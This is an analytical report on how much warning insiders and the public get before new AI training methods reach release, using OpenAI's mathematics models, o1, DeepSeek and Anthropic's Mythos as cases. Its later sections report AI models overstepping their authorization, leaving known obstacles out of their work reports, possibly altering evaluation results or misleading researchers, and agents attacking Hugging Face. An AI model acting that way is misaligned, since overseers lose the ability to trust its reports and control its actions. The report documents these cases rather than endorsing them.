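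Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold only by including how the benefits of some innovations change with scale. Most of that gain came from the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. Many of the other innovations they tested helped about equally at every size they tried. A small test is therefore a reasonable guide to most improvements, but it may be least reliable for the rare one that matters most. They warn that such an innovation may look modest until a laboratory uses substantial compute on it.

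*Algorithmic progress in language models* found instead that changes in scaling exponents had contributed very little. That study fitted formulas to the published results of many models rather than training new ones for comparison. In such data, newer algorithms usually come with more compute, so it is hard to tell whether a method became more useful with scale or was simply better. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by running experiments, but they had to extrapolate from small models to the size of frontier runs, and a small error in the exponent would change the total a lot.

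*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their evidence of a bias towards large scale and works out a possible consequence. Let P be a model's capability, T its training compute and A the quality of the available algorithms. The conventional assumption is P = A × T, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme case of scale-dependent progress, the formula is instead

P = min(A, T) × T

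Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, so capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 makes no difference because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 increases capability to 10,000. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithms, such as one from automated research, would have a limited effect until laboratories had more compute.

The paper also offers a different explanation for the bias. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to use more compute and looked for methods to suit it. The techniques in this section fit this explanation. Sparse attention saves nothing on short texts, the constraint in mHC matters most in deep models, and Muon's advantage is greatest with large batches. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for improvements to models of a fixed size and find more of them than the historical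 record suggests. Participants in the contests that made Muon known were looking for improvements of this kind, and Muon was also useful in models thousands of times larger.

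## OpenAI's mathematics models: results shown before release

MiniMax and DeepSeek published the methods they tested, whereas OpenAI has published mathematical results from unreleased models without explaining how it trained them. In July 2025, it announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high school students. In October 2026, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a much newer unreleased model.

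### The 2025 olympiad model

IMO contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day, and must write full proofs worth up to seven points each. OpenAI's model worked under the same time limits without tools or internet access. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade the proofs, and they agreed that five were correct. That gave the model 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Of the 630 students, 26 did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). The grading wasn't official, but OpenAI posted the proofs for anyone to check.

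Alex Wei, who led the project, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the ideas started coming together "maybe six months ago" (around the start of 2025) and that the final push took a couple of months. The core team was Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, who had also worked on o1. The project took more than three people and two months, because the team relied on OpenAI's existing work on pre-training, RL and inference, and Wei had been developing the technique for a while before the other two joined him.

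The early sign was progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions that a program could mark. Proofs are harder to mark because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have no steps in common, and one false step can invalidate a five-page argument. People can grade proofs, but not fast enough for RL. At 512 answers per training step, as in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run, 10,000 steps would produce about 5 million proofs, which would take more than 400 years of full-time work to grade at ten minutes each. A month before the contest, Terence Tao said in a podcast, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

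OpenAI hasn't explained how it got around this. Hsu told Scientific American that one of the project's contributions was the ability to grade outputs that aren't single answers. A model may have done the grading, but that is a guess.

Wei said another early sign was that the model had begun to recognise when it couldn't solve a problem. The team used a lot of compute on the sixth olympiad problem, but the model eventually gave no answer rather than a false proof. Earlier reasoning models often produced convincing wrong answers, which mathematicians had to check line by line.

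Towards the end, the team let the model think for hours instead of minutes. Hsu remembers a long evaluation on an internal test set, which Wei graded by hand. The results made her think the model might be able to win gold. She didn't give the score or the date.

### How insiders judged the odds

Colleagues were sceptical when Wei proposed the technique but let him pursue it. Brown told Sequoia Capital that some still had doubts after strong evidence appeared.

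About two months before the contest, Brown was willing to bet that the model would win gold. Another OpenAI researcher told him there was "really no chance" and said he would gladly risk $2 to win $1 betting against it. Brown took this to mean that the researcher put the chance of gold below one third, since the bet would be a good one only in that case. They never made the bet, because the researcher felt it would be bad form to bet against the team.

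Brown didn't give a probability of his own. Wei thought the team had a strong chance but that much would depend on the problems, because the model was weaker at hard combinatorics. Hsu said the mood wasn't very optimistic and that, a month or two before the contest, the model still seemed to need quite a bit of improvement.

People can disagree this much even when they read the evidence similarly. Suppose everyone expected the model to fail the hardest problem, so that gold required full marks on the other five. If the model had an 80% chance of full marks on each of those, its chance of gold would be 0.8^5, or 33%. With a 95% chance on each, it would be 77%. An internal test of 20 problems can't reliably distinguish 80% from 95%, because a model that solves 90% of such problems would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A larger test would have required many more hours of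 computation and expert grading.

The researchers also had to forecast their own progress over the next two months, which no test of the existing model could measure. The gold medal doesn't prove that Brown's estimate was better, since events with a 30% chance are not rare. Losing a single point would also have meant silver.

Brown didn't say how much of the evidence the other researcher had seen, so the disagreement may have come partly from different information. But working at OpenAI evidently wasn't enough to make someone confident. Prediction markets, using slightly stricter criteria, put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 below 20%, and the sceptical researcher may have been no more optimistic.

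### What OpenAI said about releasing it

Wei said at the announcement that OpenAI had no plans to release this model or a similar one in the coming months, and that GPT-5, due soon, was unrelated. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, then said a public release was possible by the end of the year.

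Tworek said that ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched the same week, ran on an earlier version of the same RL system with an older base model, so part of the method may already have been public. But Hsu told Sequoia Capital that the team still hoped to improve the agent with its techniques for hard-to-check tasks. The two systems probably shared general training infrastructure, and the agent may not have used what was new in the olympiad model.

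Hsu told Scientific American that the new capabilities weren't in GPT-5 but that OpenAI hoped to integrate them into later models. OpenAI didn't name those models, so the time from the first ideas to release is unknown. If one had come out in December 2025, as Tworek thought possible, it would have been about eleven months. The starting point is also approximate, because Wei dated the ideas and not the first encouraging result.

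### Later results from unreleased models

OpenAI continued to publish results from unreleased models. In February 2026, it attempted First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by mathematicians who had kept the solutions private. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the attempt as building on earlier work, including the olympiad result, but does not name a product.

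Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI mostly used a model it was still training, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. He thought at least six of the solutions were probably correct, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. The organisers' tests of public models had produced only two correct solutions. That comparison probably overstates the new model's advantage, because human experts worked alongside it. Pachocki also said the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

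In one later case, outsiders could connect the results to a product. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented progress on ten long-standing open problems. The software developer Simon Willison was discussing the results on his blog by 1 August 2026 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and credited it with results of this kind, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The public therefore saw what Astra could do about a month before its release.

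| Result | Published | Released model that OpenAI linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | none named |
| First Proof attempts | February 2026 | none named |
| Disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture | May 2026 | none named |
| Ten advances | by 1 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes proof | 8 September 2026 | none named |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | none named |

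### The model behind the 2026 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the 722 manuscripts to the internal model that the company had already used on the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid motion can break down when the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can.

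OpenAI has said very little about how it trained the model. NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* reports that OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable" than Astra and that it had been in training since 28 August. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* says the mathematics project began on that date. NDTV Profit's account fits OpenAI's timeline better, because the agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started, which puts the start on 1 or 2 September.

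If so, the model had been training for only about eight days when it produced the proof. Pre-training alone usually takes much longer, so 28 August probably marks the start of a later stage, such as RL on an existing base model. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a "step change in performance" was one reason it started the project on 1 September. The public learned of the model a week later. OpenAI didn't say what caused the step change, or whether the model used a new training method.

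In the October experiment, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and used one fixed procedure for most results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families and said the average result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It didn't publish the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

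OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the mathematics model responsibly, but gave no date. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes Astra for professional work, coding and computer use. It is unclear whether Astra is connected to the mathematics model.

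### What outsiders have checked

Much of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. A Lean check shows that the formal theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the theorem states what they meant to prove. For example, if someone meant to write a theorem about all fluids but accidentally covered only fluids at rest, Lean would still accept a correct proof of it.

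Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but mathematicians who study the paper can't assume that a computer has verified its argument.

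Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the October release had Lean proofs soon after publication. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release hasn't endorsed the findings. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called publication the start of a process because people still need time to understand the work.

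Later in October, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the first part of another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. It let five outside physicists examine the proof. On 10 November, after checking that the Lean version matched the problem, they said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But they said they didn't fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published.

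### What a result shows without its method

A correct proof is good evidence that a laboratory has a system able to produce it, and outsiders can check the proof without knowing anything about the training. The laboratory must have had the system by the day it published the result, so if the system depended on a new training method, the lead time is at least the gap between publication and release.

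The result doesn't reveal which part of the system was responsible. Better pre-training, better RL, longer thinking and more attempts can all raise a score. Suppose a model has only a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

If the laboratory can pick out the correct proof, this model will look as good as one that succeeds 92% of the time on its first attempt. Brown confirmed that the olympiad system ran several agents in parallel but did not say how much computation they used. A member of the Lean community (2025) pointed out that the model had as much time as the students, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how much compute it used in that time.

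Google DeepMind's system matched OpenAI's 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, with access to good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on approaching the IMO, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Tworek said OpenAI's model had received very little olympiad-specific work. The score alone therefore could not show how the two companies' training methods differed.

How often a system fails also matters. The olympiad had six fixed problems, so outsiders could count the model's one failure. When OpenAI published its ten advances, Willison noted that it hadn't said how many attempts had failed. The October release was more informative. Its 372 families amount to about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. The figure of three hours per result also leaves out the failures. If every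 problem had taken three hours, OpenAI would have used about 32 hours of compute per published family.

Outsiders can't rule out help from the training data either. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on questions related to Navier–Stokes for almost a year, putting their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. He says OpenAI told him the model hadn't looked up user data, but didn't say whether it had been trained on the sessions. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the drafts, but if it did, the proof would be weaker evidence that the model can find new ideas.

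A single score also doesn't show how the method scales, and OpenAI has published no equivalent of the o1 curves for either the olympiad model or the 2026 one. A series of results over time shows that OpenAI's systems are improving, but the base model, the training and the compute per problem may all have changed from one result to the next.

Forecasters have had trouble using such results to make predictions. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several Lean checkers accepted all 17 million lines of the proof.

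## How many months of warning the cases show

OpenAI's o1 is the only method with reasonably firm dates for both its first internal sign and its release. People inside the company had about ten or eleven months' warning, but the public had no official warning.

The other cases have gaps. In the table, dates marked "recalled" come from participants' memories, those marked "reported" come from the press, and those marked "inferred" are based on other dates. Unmarked dates come mostly from the developers' own publications.

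| Method or model | First internal sign | Announcement | Release | Lead time | Did early results predict performance at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | unknown, but training ended in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | at least 7 months (inferred) | yes for loss, mostly for coding scores |
| GPT-4.5 | unknown, but work began around spring 2023 (recalled) | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | unknown | not disclosed |
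| o1 | October or November 2023 (recalled) | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9.5 to 11.5 months | no published forecast |
| DeepSeek-R1 | unknown, possibly before September 2024 (inferred) | November 2024 (preview) | November 2024 (preview), January 2025 (R1) | unknown | no on two small models, yes on a larger one |
| MiniMax's linear attention | unknown | 2025 | 2025 | unknown | no |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | around January 2025 (recalled) | July 2025 | none named | unknown | insiders disagreed |
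| DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections | before the end of 2025 (inferred) | December 2025 | April 2026 | at least 4 months (inferred) | worked in a far larger model, but with no controlled comparison |
| DeepSeek's Engram memory | by January 2026 (inferred) | January 2026 | September 2026 | at least 8 months (inferred) | unknown |
| OpenAI's 2026 mathematics model | by 1 September 2026 (reported) | 8 September 2026 | none named | unknown | unknown |

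The entries that begin "at least" are minimums, so averaging them with o1's figure would not give a typical lead time.

How much notice the public gets depends mostly on whether a laboratory publishes its methods. DeepSeek's papers came out four and eight months before the models that used them, and Muon was public from the start. OpenAI kept o1's method secret. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, told Sequoia Capital that people outside the frontier laboratories probably no longer see most of the refinements to reasoning that people inside see. While at OpenAI, he sometimes read an academic paper and realised that researchers elsewhere had rediscovered something the company had found long before.

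### Where to start the clock

The lead time for o1 changes enormously with the choice of starting point.

| Starting point | Basis | Months until o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins experiments with test-time compute, 2020 | McGrew's memory | 44 to 56 |
| OpenAI develops the idea of reasoning, 2021 | McGrew's memory, plus the GPT-Zero rumour | 32 to 44 |
| Brown becomes convinced, October or November 2023 | Brown's memory | 9.5 to 11.5 |
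| OpenAI announces o1, 12 September 2024 | dated post | 0 |

OpenAI had been working towards reasoning models for three or four years, counting from 2020 or 2021. But a person inside the company in 2021 could not have known whether or when the work would succeed, so the late 2023 date is the better one for measuring how much warning there was that the method worked.

McGrew remembers the direction as fairly obvious by 2020. He says he and his colleagues had just trained GPT-3 and knew they needed more pre-training, models that handle images as well as text, and eventually a model that could use a computer. Brown remembers colleagues still arguing in 2023 over whether the reasoning results mattered. Both accounts can be right, since it is easier to agree on what a model should eventually do than to recognise which experiment will lead to it.

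Computer use took even longer than reasoning. McGrew says two people worked on it at OpenAI before Anthropic's founders left. One of the two went to Anthropic, which later released a model that could use a computer, and the other developed OpenAI's equivalent, Operator. McGrew attributes the delay of many years to the models' poor handling of images. An early project like this shows what a laboratory wants to build, but a capability the project needs may be years away.

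Stated goals are an even weaker form of warning. One of Sequoia Capital's hosts remembers that Sam Altman's slides included an olympiad gold medal when he pitched OpenAI to the firm in 2021, and the company achieved it four years later. Alex Wei, who led the winning project, says that when he joined OpenAI he thought gold in 2025 was really unlikely.

### Finished models that wait for release

Part of the lead time comes after a model is trained, when its developer can test it directly and small experiments no longer matter. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4 about seven months after training it. Nobody has said how o1's ten or eleven months were divided between developing the method, training the model and preparing it for release.

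In 2026, companies gave more dates for this last stage, because they restricted some models on safety grounds.

| Model | Earliest known internal date | Limited outside access | General access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models | 24 February 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026, as Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by 1 August 2026 (inferred) | 3 September 2026 | within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | by late September 2026 | none | none |

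Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card. It published the card six weeks later, on 7 April. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general use because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company formed a group of partners, Project Glasswing, to strengthen existing software first, and announced no plans for a commercial release.

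General users got a model of this class in June, about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did. It was a new model, not the one from February. Anthropic released it in two forms: Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to trusted partners. Anthropic may have spent part of the interval on further training, so the delay may not have been only for safety. But the public had about two months between the system card and Fable 5 to prepare for such a model, and it had no such time before o1.

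OpenAI's Astra had a shorter documented wait. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances, and that the company could not rule out the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, which could delay any release. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the coming days. OpenAI had not published a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how much the slowdown delayed the release.

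Laboratories may also give their own staff access in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. The model then goes through a period of restricted use before it becomes more widely available within the company as a coding agent. Most employees may therefore first use a model well after the people who trained it have seen what it can do. The card doesn't give dates for these stages.

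OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held the model back in late September because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, about seven weeks later.

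It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 is a retrained GPT-6.1 or a separate model. The second problem had not entirely gone away. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

A shelved model makes lead times harder to measure. If OpenAI first used a new training method in GPT-6.1 and kept it for GPT-6.2, the method's lead time grew by several weeks for reasons that may have been unrelated to it. If OpenAI dropped the method along with the model, the method has no lead time, so it will never appear in a table of cases.

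### Promising results that came to nothing

Brown's date is public because o1 succeeded. Most projects at a laboratory are never discussed in an interview, and some of them must have produced exciting results at first.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how much this matters. Suppose it runs 300 projects, about as many as OpenAI had on its list in 2025, and exactly one of them is a new training paradigm. A small test passes 90% of true paradigms and 10% of everything else. On average, 0.9 true paradigms and 29.9 other projects will pass. The chance that a project that passed is the real one is

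0.9 / (0.9 + 29.9) = 2.9%

If the laboratory retests the projects that passed, and the second test is independent of the first, a project that passes again has a 21% chance of being the true paradigm. Each further independent pass multiplies the odds by nine, because a true paradigm is nine times as likely to pass as any other project.

| Tests passed | Projects left, on average | Chance that each one is the paradigm | Chance that the paradigm has survived |
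|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8 | 3% | 90% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 21% | 81% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 71% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 96% | 66% |

A laboratory that requires four passes will rarely scale up a method that doesn't work, but the last column shows that it will reject the real paradigm a third of the time.

If the paradigm succeeds, someone writing its history may say that the laboratory knew from the first pass, and will leave out the 30 or so other projects that passed the same test at around the same time. The first pass would give the longest lead time but the least reliable warning. A warning that was right most of the time would need a third pass, which could come months later.

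This makes the sceptics at OpenAI look more reasonable. Someone who dismissed every project after a single good result would be right 97% of the time. Brown himself was convinced only after several rounds of experiments.

The second test helps much less if it shares the first one's flaws. Suppose half of the false passes come from a mistake that the second test repeats, such as a badly tuned baseline or training data that contains the test questions. Those projects will all pass again, along with 10% of the other false ones, so the chance that a method works after two passes is only about 5% instead of 21%. A second test is more useful if it uses a different model size, different problems and a different team.

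The result also depends on how rare new paradigms are, and one in 300 may be too high. McGrew counts only three fundamental ideas behind progress towards AGI: language models built on transformers, the scaling of their pre-training, and reasoning. He told Sequoia Capital that he doesn't expect another by 2035, though he called this view potentially controversial and said he half hoped to be wrong. If only one project in 3,000 is a new paradigm, a project that passes twice has less than a 3% chance of being one.

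A laboratory could measure its false-alarm rate by recording every promising result when it appears and later checking which ones led to a released model. OpenAI could perhaps do this from its write-ups of failed projects. Outsiders see only the successes and the few failures that laboratories choose to describe.

### Whether lead times are changing

One well-dated case can't show a trend, and a longer list of recent cases could easily suggest a false one. Suppose half of a laboratory's successful methods take 10 months to reach the public and half take 30. All the methods that first looked promising four years ago have now come out, after an average of 20 months. Of those that first looked promising 18 months ago, only the fast half have come out, so their average is 10 months, and lead times appear to have halved when they haven't changed.

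More frequent releases should shorten the wait for some methods. A method that is ready at a random time waits, on average, half the interval between suitable models. DeepSeek went about 16 months between V3 and V4, its next new architecture, which implies an average wait of eight months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which implies an average wait of five or six weeks.

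The shorter interval applies only to methods that can be added by updating an existing model. McGrew says a new architecture requires redoing pre-training and then all the reasoning training. He also expects reasoning to improve more slowly, because he thinks the steps after tool use will be much less obvious.

AI systems that run experiments could shorten the testing stage. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety rules. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, in one of the tests the model receives the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause of the failure. In another, it has to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy, a task much like the contests that made Muon known.

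Mowshowitz calls the improvement on the second test huge, but he doesn't think the tests give a great picture on their own and would combine them with researchers' experience of using the model. To him, the model looks extremely impressive in some ways and disappointingly similar to earlier ones in others. A saving found when training one small model may also shrink at larger sizes, as it did with some optimizers.

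Even a large speed-up in research work would shorten only part of the lead time. Let H be the time researchers spend writing and debugging code, s the factor by which AI speeds this up, C the time spent waiting for training runs and evaluations, and W the wait for release. The lead time is then

H / s + C + W

With invented values of four months for the researchers' part (H), four for the runs (C) and two for the release (W), the total is ten months. If AI makes the researchers' part ten times as fast, the total falls to 6.4 months. It can't fall below six unless the runs or the release also get faster.

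Having AI run experiments could also make the results less trustworthy. OpenAI warns in its system card that a model might alter evaluation results or mislead researchers about experiments. A model that leaves known obstacles out of its reports could cause a milder form of this problem. In the hypothetical laboratory, if careless reporting raised the false-pass rate from 10% to 20%, the chance that a project was real after two passes would fall from 21% to 6%. The laboratory would then need more tests to reach the same confidence, using up some of the time it had saved.

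Brown argues that the time models spend thinking limits how quickly researchers can test them. He told Sequoia Capital that if a model thinks for a month, testing it takes a month. If each experiment depends on the last, ten experiments would take 15 hours with a model that thinks for an hour and a half, and 30 weeks with one that thinks for three weeks. He told Latent Space in 2025 that this was perhaps the strongest argument for expecting slow progress.

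He also gave two reasons why the limit might matter less than it seems. Models were learning to do more with the same amount of thinking, and faster models made experiments easier to repeat. A laboratory can also test a model at shorter thinking times and extrapolate the results to longer ones, as long as the trend holds and the model can solve some of the problems quickly.

Later results support the more optimistic side. In the olympiad interview, Wei estimated that research mathematics takes people about 1,500 hours per problem, a thousand times as long as an olympiad problem, and he called the Millennium problems "still very far away". Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof in about 88 hours, though they worked in parallel and the total computation may have been enormous. Wei had seen the olympiad model's results before almost anyone else, but he could not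 predict from them what OpenAI would achieve.

Safety measures have since lengthened some lead times. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened security. It held back larger RL runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It restarted the largest while still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so the pause affected the testing of new methods as well as the training of finished models. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable systems again and, according to Bloomberg, had only recently resumed by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access.
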